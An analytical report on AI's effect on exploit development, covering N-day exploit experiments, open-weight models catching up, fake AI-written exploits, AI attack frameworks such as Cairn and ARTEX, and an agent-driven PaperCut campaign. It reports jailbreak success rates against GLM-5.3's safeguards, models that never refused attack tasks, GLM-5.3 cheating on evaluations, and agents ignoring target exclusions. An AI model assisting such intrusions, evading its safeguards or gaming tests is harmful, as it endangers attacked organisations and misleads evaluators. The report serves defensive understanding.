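In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the situation that worries defenders most, in which an attacker works out a flaw from the vendor's published fix. They gave six models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, then tested models on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so the models in the second test had to compare the compiled programs from before and after each fix.

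| Result | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14, the first after 12 minutes | 18, the first after 31 minutes |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8, the first in under an hour and all within about 12 hours | 8 |
| Crashes by Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | None |
| Cost for Mythos Preview | Not published | $2,200 for the crashes, $15,700 for the exploits |

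An exploit counted only if it worked on the vulnerable software and, for Firefox, failed on the fixed version. The models had no internet access, so they could not copy public code during the test, and all the Windows flaws came after their training data ended. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of them to crash the system and wrote a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Organisations that use such ratings to decide what to patch first may be leaving some flaws unpatched for too long.

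For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. That period includes time before any attacker started work, so AI saves less labour than the drop from months to hours suggests. The experiment's times are also best cases, because each is the fastest of three attempts.

Neither set of exploits was a complete remote attack. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's defences. The Windows exploits gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the machine. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes beforehand, while a real attacker would have to recognise them among many ordinary changes.

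An experiment by Epoch AI removed several of these limits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the whole Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. GLM-5.3 received a Firefox release and everything public on the day of that release, and had to choose the flaws itself (KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026)).

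To succeed, GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It did this for all six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), each took between 12 and 48 hours, and a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent.

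The six successes are not independent, because in each one GLM-5.3 also needed the same unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The experiment doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 could have attacked Firefox without that flaw, and the failure on Chrome suggests that success depends a good deal on the target.

These results also make zero-day statistics harder to interpret. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox sample, fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they were published in the source code. An attack during that gap would count as a zero-day in Mandiant's data, which start from the patch's release. A rise in zero-days could therefore come partly from attackers who read fixes early, as well as from those who find their own flaws.

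### How soon open-weight models catch up

A restricted model helps only the people its developer admits, so the spread of exploit writing depends on how soon others can get an equivalent model. Lbath and colleagues identified when an AI system first did a task on real software without human intervention and with mostly correct results. They then looked for the first system that anyone could sign up for, and the first open-weight model, to do the same.

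| Comparison | Delay behind the first or leading system |
|---|---|
| Public systems, mostly correct results | Within 7 months |
| Open-weight models, mostly correct results in finding and proving flaws | About 10 months |
| Public systems, expert accuracy in finding and proving flaws | About 9 months |
| Open-weight models, expert accuracy in finding and proving flaws | About 14 months |
| Open-weight models on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |

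The delays for work on real software are upper bounds because a model may have been capable of the work for months before somebody used it and published the result. The benchmark delay avoids this problem because it runs from one model's release to another's, but it still ranges widely, from 5.4 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

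The most recent delay for exploit writing was shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and Lbath and colleagues quote the result. GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of this strength to become widely available in six to twelve months, but it took about three.

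Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn about open models because it sells closed ones. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models.

Open weights matter for commodity use because they remove the developer's control. The company behind a closed model can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. CAISI had some of these safeguards switched off before testing the US models, so ordinary customers get less help with exploits than the scores suggest. A person who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, but may not need to. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it, and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

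Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time to find and fix flaws, and Z.ai can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A downloadable model could also let an unskilled person have an exploit written for a flaw that no commodity tool covers. At $1,000 or $2,000, such an exploit is cheap for a ransomware group, but a Metasploit module is free. Poorer attackers may still wait for someone to share an exploit, though one person who pays for it and publishes it would be enough to supply them all.

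The delay between restricted and open-weight models gives defenders time to install fixes. Suppose a vendor fixes a difficult flaw in April, when only a restricted model can exploit it, and an open-weight model can do so by August. Organisations then have four months to install the fix. In the records that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied, installing a fix took a median of 100 days. At that pace, slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines would be patched in time.

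Straightforward hacking no longer requires the strongest models, according to a commentary in Lawfare, and a model that runs on the attacker's own computer would be enough. Many criminals therefore don't need to wait for the strongest models. The wait matters most for attacks on hard targets such as browsers and operating systems.

### From the laboratory to an attack

Most of these tests start with a known flaw, which saves the attacker a lot of searching. Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 new CVE records in October 2026, and an attacker has to decide which are worth the money.

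Two tests on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, show how much a model's results can depend on the targets it is given. Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 search 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. In simulation, they found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. Cheng and colleagues later gave newer models 12 contracts that attackers had already exploited, and Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation. Mythos Preview was a better model, but the researchers had also given it contracts that were known to be vulnerable and held a lot of money.

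The controlled environment is a weaker objection, at least for writing exploits. In the laboratory, a model has the exact version of the software and can crash it without limit. Attackers can recreate these conditions for any software they can download or buy, including Firefox, Linux and Windows. They can't easily copy a bank's private web service or an industrial control system with unusual settings, so the laboratory results are less relevant to those targets.

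Models can also score well on controlled tests by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some evaluations. Results are less trustworthy without safeguards like those of Xiao and colleagues, who reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine and checked that it used the assigned flaw.

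The experiments mostly measure how often a model succeeds. In 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for one. For a commodity tool, it matters more how often the finished exploit works on other people's machines. An attacker can tolerate an inconsistent model, because failed attempts on their own machines cost money but alert nobody.

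There is less evidence about whether AI can write reliable exploits. ExploitBench reruns exploits with the contents of memory arranged differently, which catches some exploits that worked by luck. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits often failed. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's developers, had discussed the approach it used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. But these tests don't run one exploit across the many versions and configurations that a Metasploit module has to handle.

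Epoch AI's test suggests that attackers may be able to skip the work of making one exploit run on several versions of a program. GLM-5.3 built a separate exploit for each of six Firefox releases. At $1,000 per release, this is affordable for software with a few common versions, but it would be far more expensive for a product that every customer configures differently.

An attacker who has written an exploit must still use it unnoticed. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best public closed models in six and seven. The network had no defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a real network, an agent that set off alarms could lose its access long before the last step.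 Better evidence therefore has to come from actual intrusions, such as the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026, in which attackers built exploits during the attack.

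## Public exploit code and AI attack frameworks

People who can't write an exploit have to get one from someone else. AI could help them by increasing the supply of working exploit code or by carrying out the attack itself inside a ready-made framework. Exploit code and attack frameworks both became more plentiful in 2025 and 2026, but much of the exploit code was useless.

VulnCheck's researchers check exploit code posted online before adding it to the firm's database. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they reviewed more than 20,000 exploits and written analyses in 2025, and more than 17,800 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. That is about 1,700 a month in 2025 and 2,400 a month in 2026, an increase of roughly 40%.

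These totals measure how much the team had to read, not how many exploits worked. CVE records more than doubled in Lbath and colleagues' data. They grew faster than the amount of exploit code, so the amount of public exploit code per new flaw probably fell.

The figures for 2025 alone don't show a breakthrough either. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of that year's flaws. By its measure, the number of flaws with an exploit within the year rose by 16.5%. The firm links much of the growth to AI-written code, some of which did not work. If CVE records continued at the pace of the first ten months, about 22% of the year's flaws had exploit code. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute reported 23% years before AI could write exploits. The two collections differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a large rise in the share of flaws with exploit code should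 have been visible.

### Repositories without exploits

Between 14% and 20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks comes from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. VulnCheck's reviewers used to accept about 51% of the exploits they found there, but in 2026 they accepted about 45%.

| Reason for rejection | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| No exploit (the most common reason) | An empty placeholder, a summary, or a script that only checks whether a machine is vulnerable |
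| Fake and AI-written (the second most common) | Code that looks like an exploit but does not work |
| Malicious | A fake that is also harmful |
| Payment link | An offer to sell a supposed exploit |
| Obfuscated | Code that its author has made unreadable |
| Fork | A copy of somebody else's repository |

AI adds to both of the largest categories, because many of the repositories without an exploit contain only an AI-written summary. Peterson thinks people publish the fakes to spread disinformation, attract attention or improve their CVs. Some of the rejected material is still useful. For example, an administrator may need a script that checks for a flaw without exploiting it.

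The number of real exploits can rise even when the acceptance rate falls. For every 1,000 repositories submitted to GitHub in 2025, 510 passed review. If submissions grew by 40%, as VulnCheck's total did, there would be 1,400 in 2026, of which 630 would pass. Accepted code would have grown by 24% and rejected code by 57%. GitHub's true growth may differ from the total, but accepted code increased as long as submissions rose by more than about 13%.

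### The cost of bad exploit code

Fake exploits are now common when a flaw attracts a lot of attention. On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google's researchers found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

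Unskilled attackers have the most trouble with fake exploits, since they can't easily tell them from real ones that need a small repair. They may also infect their own computers by running a malicious fake. A skilled attacker loses less time, and an AI agent could try one candidate after another until something worked. Peterson points out that the fakes have few GitHub stars, which are similar to likes, and concludes that they don't fool many people. A low star count is weak evidence, because someone can download and run code without starring it.

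Many commercial security products treat a new GitHub repository as a sign that a flaw has become more dangerous, and Peterson warns that they do so without checking the code. Their customers may then hurry to fix a flaw that nobody can exploit while a more urgent one waits. The warning suits VulnCheck's business, but the same fake exploits can also mislead researchers. A fake posted on the day of disclosure can give a flaw a "first public exploit" date weeks before a real exploit exists.

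### From exploit code to a Metasploit module

A Metasploit module is better evidence than a GitHub repository that an exploit has been packaged for others to use, because people other than its author must be able to run it. The most direct test of whether AI has shortened the path to commodity attack tools would therefore be to compare the delay between a flaw's disclosure and its first Metasploit module before and after 2025, measured the same way in both periods.

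VulnCheck's totals show how much code appeared, not how long anyone took to package it. The delays Lbath and colleagues report for public exploit code don't show this either, because a rough proof of concept may appear online long before a module does.

Metasploit is open-source and its change history is public, so researchers can date each module, though the dates would take some care to interpret. Contributors choose which flaws to work on, and a burst of modules for old flaws would raise the average delay between a flaw and its module even if new flaws were getting modules faster. Maintainers also review contributions before releasing them, so if AI cut the time to write a module from a week to an hour, a review queue could hide most of the improvement.

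### HexStrike AI and the forum posts

A Metasploit module holds one finished exploit, which the user has to match to a vulnerable machine. An AI attack framework connects a language model to a collection of security tools. The user supplies a target and a goal, and the model selects what to try, processes the results and writes new code when necessary. Developers usually present these frameworks as penetration testing tools, the same defence that Metasploit's supporters offered in 2003.

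HexStrike AI was the first AI attack framework to cause wide alarm, in September 2025. Citrix had just disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage traffic to their applications. Check Point (2025) reported that within 12 hours, people on criminal forums were discussing how HexStrike might help them attack NetScaler, and that at least one later claimed to have succeeded. The firm wrote that the old barrier of needing skilled staff and weeks of work "seems to have collapsed".

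Other accounts of the same posts range from cautious to certain. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* calls the evidence "dark web chatter" and the people involved "alleged threat actors". Check Point Research wrote only that attackers "tried to repurpose" the framework, in a bulletin. But the OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, treats the harm as established. The entry relies on news coverage, so it adds no new evidence.

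People on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate, such as building a reputation or finding buyers. Attacks on NetScaler at the time don't prove their claims either. One of the three flaws was already a zero-day, as SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* notes, so some attackers had a working exploit before the forum discussion began. The posts are good evidence that criminals wanted to use HexStrike within hours of a disclosure, but poor evidence that it worked.

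### Cairn and its victims

The evidence for Cairn, another open-source framework, is much stronger. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign that one operator or a small team ran in August and September 2026. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that its purpose was to collect intelligence for China. Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to, or took data from, 10 of them.

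The targets included seven companies in the semiconductor and advanced-manufacturing supply chain, three organisations in defence or defence policy, and four human rights and civil society groups. Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union, though the attackers may have copied fewer. They also reached about 500 user records in a system connected to a defence-policy programme.

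Operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. All of them used Chinese open-weight models, and none of the models refused.

Even so, these attackers were not beginners. They had added a private set of exploitation skills that the public version of Cairn lacks, and for one target they supplied previously gathered information about its remote-access system. Most of the weaknesses they used were ordinary, such as poor passwords, faulty access checks and old published flaws. Unit 42 concludes that AI allowed more attacks on more targets but did not make the attacks more complex.

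Other people were using Cairn too. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports that at least three groups used it, some of them interested in stealing money. The security company NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet that were probably part of malicious operations (Snorre, 2026, *Inside Cairn*). It also found many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were accidentally exposing their clients' weaknesses.

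Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, added to the list of targets. Google's threat researchers had seen Cairn and a similar framework, PentAGI, in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia. Otto, who summarises the findings, calls these organisations targets, which does not mean that the attackers got in.

### ARTEX after its removal

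ARTEX spread faster. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and both criminals and spies were using it within weeks, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. One ARTEX agent divides the user's goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record what they find.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the most serious known results. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, made it possible to access more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI cites other organisations' reports for these figures, so its notice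 does not independently confirm them.

The widest campaign came from Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that the security firm CrowdStrike has traced back to 2021. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days from 17 October (Trent, *ARTEX at Scale*, 2026). This figure also counts targets, so the number of break-ins may be far smaller. A human operator directed the agents but did not have to work through the targets one at a time. AI costs reached $1,500 for some ARTEX campaigns (Le Monde Informatique, *Artex*, 2026). By comparison, Epoch AI paid about $1,000 for a single Firefox exploit.

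Autumn-27 took down the ARTEX repository on 8 October, nine days before the Vapor Panda campaign began. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. Google issued advice for defenders in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on 30 October. In early November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a total of 8,427 exposed consoles by December, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal.

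The two counts may use different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. Researchers and professional testers also run consoles, and a console that moves to a new internet address could be counted twice. But taking down the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading. The same may happen with CyberStrikeAI, an AI penetration-testing tool. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the tool's open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. Independent copies remain online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

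It is less clear how many of ARTEX's users are unskilled. The FBI warns that people with "minimal technical expertise" can run complex attacks with it, and the design makes that plausible. But Vapor Panda had five years of experience, and the team behind the Cairn campaign had prepared its own add-ons. Both cases show experienced attackers handling more targets, rather than beginners succeeding where they would once have failed. Successful beginners may be harder to identify, because investigators name the groups they already follow.

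Some evidence from Anthropic supports the FBI's concern. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users no longer differed from low-risk ones in technical skill, but in their ability to coordinate AI systems and tools through an attack. A framework like ARTEX provides much of that coordination ready-made. However, Anthropic can see only its own customers, and the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems that researchers have examined use Chinese models most often.

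### Whether attackers still need packaged exploits

If an agent can write an exploit for any software it encounters, people may have little reason to package exploits in advance. Google has found one such system. According to Otto, Russian-speaking hackers built a set of agents that watches for patches in widely used software, works out what each one fixes, then writes and launches an exploit with no human involved. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had aimed it at French media, entertainment and education websites. Such a group would not have to wait for a Metasploit module or search through hundreds of fake exploits.

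Cairn has also exploited a flaw that a collection of public exploits would not have covered. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) reports that in one attack, Cairn's agents exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts.

Capable attackers have never depended entirely on public tools. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Somebody had written those exploits privately, with or without AI. Attackers who can't write their own exploits need packaged tools, and the question for them is whether an AI agent is a good substitute.

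So far the agents rely heavily on existing packages. Cisco Talos found that AI frameworks run free public scanning tools and use outside services, including some that crack passwords. Attackers have also set up servers with both ARTEX and ready-made programs for controlling hacked machines. The private skills added to Cairn are a form of packaging too, since they save the model from working out the same steps for every target.

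A finished exploit also costs almost nothing to reuse, while an agent uses paid computing time on each target and may fail on one machine after succeeding on an identical one. Agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which the FBI notes may set off alarms, although defenders may have little time to respond. An attacker who wants to break into one company through any weakness it has may do better with an agent. But someone who wants to attack the same flaw on hundreds of servers still has good reason to build a dedicated tool, as the attackers did for PaperCut in 2026.

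## The PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026

PaperCut, an Australian company, makes software that schools, libraries and offices use to track printing and charge for it. Many customers run the software on their own servers, some of which anyone on the internet can reach. On 27 August 2026 the company warned that attackers were breaking into these servers through a previously unknown weakness, which turned out to be two flaws used together. By 2 September another attacker had used AI agents to break into at least 440 of the servers.

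Researchers know a great deal about this attacker. GreyNoise (2026), a security firm that watches attackers through a network of decoy machines, had tracked the attacker's main server since early July, when the server was involved in attacks on other companies' products. GreyNoise believes the operator, who may have been more than one person, probably speaks Russian. Blackpoint, which monitors companies' networks for intruders, stopped an attack on a customer, traced it to the same server, and found working files that the operator had left exposed there. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) draws on those files.

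The two accounts agree on when the work began and how it developed. They may be based partly on the same records, so Blackpoint's account is not a fully independent check.

### From the first attack to 440 servers

Someone else exploited the flaws before the operator did. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attack on 26 August, the day before the advisory, that lasted less than two minutes. In *Behind the scenes* (2026), PaperCut's chief executive recounts that the first customer reported a break-in at 9:42 the next morning, Australian time. The company released an emergency patch about 16 and a half hours later. Researchers at the security firm watchTowr soon found a way around it, and PaperCut released a second patch the same day.

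PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) gives the patch times in Australian time, which the table converts to UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Earliest known attack, by someone else |
| 26 August, 23:42 | A customer reports a break-in to PaperCut |
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases the first patch |
| 28 August, 10:42 | PaperCut releases the second patch |
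| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator starts work |
| 31 August, 16:09 | A new scanning tool finds 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut releases the third patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign begins |
| 1 September, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers reached |
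| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, with at least 440 servers reached |

The campaign reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds and 78 in its first hour. GreyNoise identified 395 organisations in 48 countries but could not name the owners of some other servers. The United States had 98 of the 440 victims, more than any other country. Education accounted for 204, probably because many schools and universities use PaperCut.

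The agents reached servers much faster in the first 26 seconds than they did overall. At that initial rate they would have reached 440 servers in about 17 minutes, but they took more than 31 hours. They started with a list they had already checked, and Blackpoint's files show that much of the later work was retrying servers where something had gone wrong.

Attackers did not need AI to target many servers at once either, as the exploitation of Log4Shell had shown in 2021. The PaperCut operator's ordinary scripts could process up to 200 targets at a time, and they would run equally fast whether a person or AI wrote them. AI more likely saved time in writing and fixing the scripts.

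None of this would appear in the usual time-to-exploit figures, which measure only up to the first known attack. Mandiant's method would give minus 1 day for these flaws, and counting from the publication of the CVE records on 28 August would give minus 2 days.

### How the five days divide

The campaign began 4 days and 16 hours after the first patch. Measuring from the patch is more precise than measuring from the advisory, because PaperCut's log doesn't include the hour of the advisory.

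| Period | Length | Share of the time from patch to campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First patch to the start of the operator's work | 3 days 22½ hours | 84% |
| Start of work to the first victim | 3 hours 55 minutes | 3% |
| First victim to full control of its network | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2% |
| Overnight, with no dated events | 10 hours | 9% |
| Final work on the target list | 1½ hours | 1% |

The AI-assisted work took just under 18 hours, or less than eight if no work was done during a ten-hour gap in GreyNoise's timeline. The gap runs from 21:00 to 07:00 UTC, which is midnight to 10 a.m. in Moscow, so the operator may have been asleep if they lived in that time zone. But the timeline is a selection of events, so agents could also have been working through the night.

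If the agents had worked instantly, the campaign would have begun on the afternoon of 31 August instead of the next morning. Most of the delay came before the operator downloaded the advisory, and faster exploit writing could not have shortened that part.

Nobody outside the operation knows why the operator waited. The advisory came out on a Thursday and the work began on a Monday, so the weekend may explain the delay. The operator may also have been busy attacking other products, or waiting for other people's research. By 28 August Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) had described how the flaws worked, and on 31 August Rapid7 added that a Metasploit module was available. Searching for public exploits was one of the first things the operator's agents did.

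If the operator was busy or away, agents could watch for new patches and start work automatically, as they already do for the Russian-speaking group that Google found. Starting automatically would help less if the operator was waiting for published research, unless the model could manage without that research.

If the operator had started when the first patch came out and worked at the same pace, the campaign would have begun at about 09:55 UTC on 28 August, some 47 minutes before the second patch. Customers on version 24 of the software would still have had no patch, because PaperCut didn't release theirs until 12:08. This scenario is close to a worst case, because the operator would have had less public information to work from, but it shows how much of the defenders' time depended on when one attacker started work.

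Those days were of limited use to many customers. Huntress tracked about 2,500 PaperCut installations and found that 47% ran version 23 or older, for which no patch existed. Their owners had to upgrade or take the server off the internet, which PaperCut had advised everyone to do immediately.

The campaign also provides a rare measurement of how long packaging takes. Mass exploitation began less than 14 hours after the first break-in at a real victim. With EternalBlue, attackers who started from a finished exploit needed between ten days and four weeks to use it on a large scale.

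The comparison makes the PaperCut operator look better than it should in one respect, because their tool only had to work for the people who built it. There is no evidence that anyone else ran it, though others could have copied the exposed files. It was therefore a private tool for mass exploitation, not a commodity one. It was also unfinished when the campaign began, and the agents kept repairing it for at least two more days.

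### What the agents did and what the operator decided

GreyNoise identifies the AI model as one made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The operator ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and did not use OpenAI's own models, so any safeguards built into those models had no effect on the campaign.

An attacker evidently did not need the strongest model for this job. PaperCut is a web application, and much older models could write proofs of concept for many web flaws when Zhao and colleagues gave them enough help.

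The agents first compared the software before and after the patch to work out what PaperCut had fixed. They wrote exploits, built a private test network containing a vulnerable server, and produced a tool for checking many servers at once. The files also record tests of the tool's code and repeated corrections to it. As the campaign grew, the agents sorted the failures by cause and changed the code to deal with them. One of these changes let them finish their work on eight more victims.

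They also kept notes on what they had finished, what had gone wrong and what to try next, so a later session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. Blackpoint considers this the main benefit of AI to the operator, who no longer had to reconstruct each problem before dealing with it. The attack methods were familiar.

The agents made mistakes, as human teams do, but found and fixed them during the campaign. In one case, they lost an earlier repair while adding a feature and restored it after a later check. In another, their test for success was wrong, so the tool could report a break-in before one had happened.

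The operator's part is harder to reconstruct. Someone set up the servers and gave the agents an account with an internet scanning service. A list of countries to avoid came from earlier campaigns. At 16:04 on the first day, the software prompted the operator for permission to continue, and the scanning tool was ready five minutes later. The notes also record a request from "the user" and a long scan that the user interrupted.

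GreyNoise and Blackpoint describe the campaign's autonomy differently. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous" (Laura French, *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026). Blackpoint writes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", because nothing in the files shows a model choosing and compromising hundreds of targets without human involvement.

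Both descriptions can be accurate. Agents can carry out thousands of tasks while a person makes a handful of decisions, which here included starting the campaign. Blackpoint also points out that ordinary scripts did much of the repetitive work, such as checking which servers responded and retrying those that had failed. If GreyNoise counted those tasks as autonomous, a large share of the tasks in its count may not have needed a language model.

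The operator's agents also added the public Metasploit module as an alternative when their own exploit proved unreliable on some servers. At first, most attempts with the module failed because of a fault in how the agents ran many copies at once. After fixing the fault, they used the module regularly in the campaign.

That module had become available four days after the advisory, whereas one for EternalBlue took about a month after the exploit leaked. According to HOL's *PaperCut NG/MF unauth admin config plus class-loading* (2026), it worked against the first emergency patch but not the second. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-81578* (2026) counted eight public collections of exploit code by 2 September, examined five, and classed two of those as usable for attacks. An unskilled attacker could therefore get a PaperCut exploit in several ways within a week of the advisory, with or without an AI agent.

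### Twelve networks out of 440 servers

Breaking into a print server was often as far as the campaign got. GreyNoise's totals show how many victims remained at each stage.

| Result | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Attackers took passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Attackers took secrets from the operating system or the wider network | 147 | 33% |
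| Attackers gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The number of such victims may be 13 rather than 12, because GreyNoise's timeline places the first one in Australia but its table of countries lists none there.

Where the attackers gained full control, it took them between five and 144 minutes. They took over one American high school's network seven minutes after breaking in. Each time they gained full control, they copied the passwords for the organisation's whole network in protected form.

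The low total does not prove that the other networks were well defended. The operator left many victims alone for days after the first break-in, and GreyNoise counted only what had happened by its last observation. On 3 September, Blackpoint's files listed 398 targets for further work. The agents had marked 367 of these as failed or incomplete. GreyNoise and several incident-response firms were also contacting victims around the clock, which may have stopped some attacks from going further.

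Many attempts failed before that stage. A file from 1 September lists 291 unsuccessful targets by cause of failure. In 161 cases the exploit seemed to run but produced no result. Another 60 servers ran the attackers' commands, but the next step failed. 56 more rejected the attack earlier, and the remaining 14 timed out or failed for other reasons.

The 60 are failures in the operator's records, but GreyNoise would presumably count them as victims, because the attackers had run commands on their servers. The two firms' figures for success and failure therefore cannot be added together. The operator began the main run with 517 targets and the agents kept adding more, so the 440 break-ins probably represent a success rate below 85%.

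Ordinary defences made some difference. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web firewall, which filters out suspicious requests before they reach a server, stopped the agents completely. PaperCut's chief executive credits the first customers' monitoring systems with limiting how long the earlier attackers spent on their servers. Those systems also gave the company the evidence it needed to find the flaws, though they did not always prevent the break-in.

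The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Brazil. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 victims were in eight of those countries, including nine victims in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise treats this as an example of agents not following their instructions, though it is uncertain why they did so.

There may be a more ordinary explanation. The agents combined target lists from several sources and guessed each server's country from a downloaded database, so a wrong entry or an unfiltered list could have let some victims past the exclusions. Blackpoint also found that the exclusions changed during the campaign. A later note told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims. Apparently someone had either noticed the problem or applied the original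 list loosely.

GreyNoise could not tell whether the operator planned to steal data and demand ransoms themselves or pass their access to other criminals. In early September, CISA's catalogue listed ransomware use of the flaws as "unknown", meaning only that the agency had not confirmed any.

A later account may describe more of the same activity. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published on 15 October, uses an attacker's exposed files to reconstruct an AI-assisted operation with victims in more than 45 countries. The two operations are so similar that counting this one as a second campaign would be unwise without better evidence.

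### The 2023 attacks on PaperCut

PaperCut had a similar crisis in 2023, before AI agents could do this kind of work. The security firm Trend Micro reported two flaws to the company that January, and PaperCut fixed them on 8 March. Attackers mainly used the more serious one, CVE-2023-27350, which let them run programs on a server without logging in.

| Event | 2023 | Days after the fix | 2026 | Days after the fix |
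|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut learns of the flaws | 10 January | −57 | 26 August | −1 |
| PaperCut releases the first fix | 8 March | 0 | 27 August | 0 |
| First known attack | 13 April | 36 | 26 August | −1 |
| CISA lists the main flaw | 21 April | 44 | 31 August | 4 |
| Public exploit code is available | 24 April | 47 | By 31 August | 4 |
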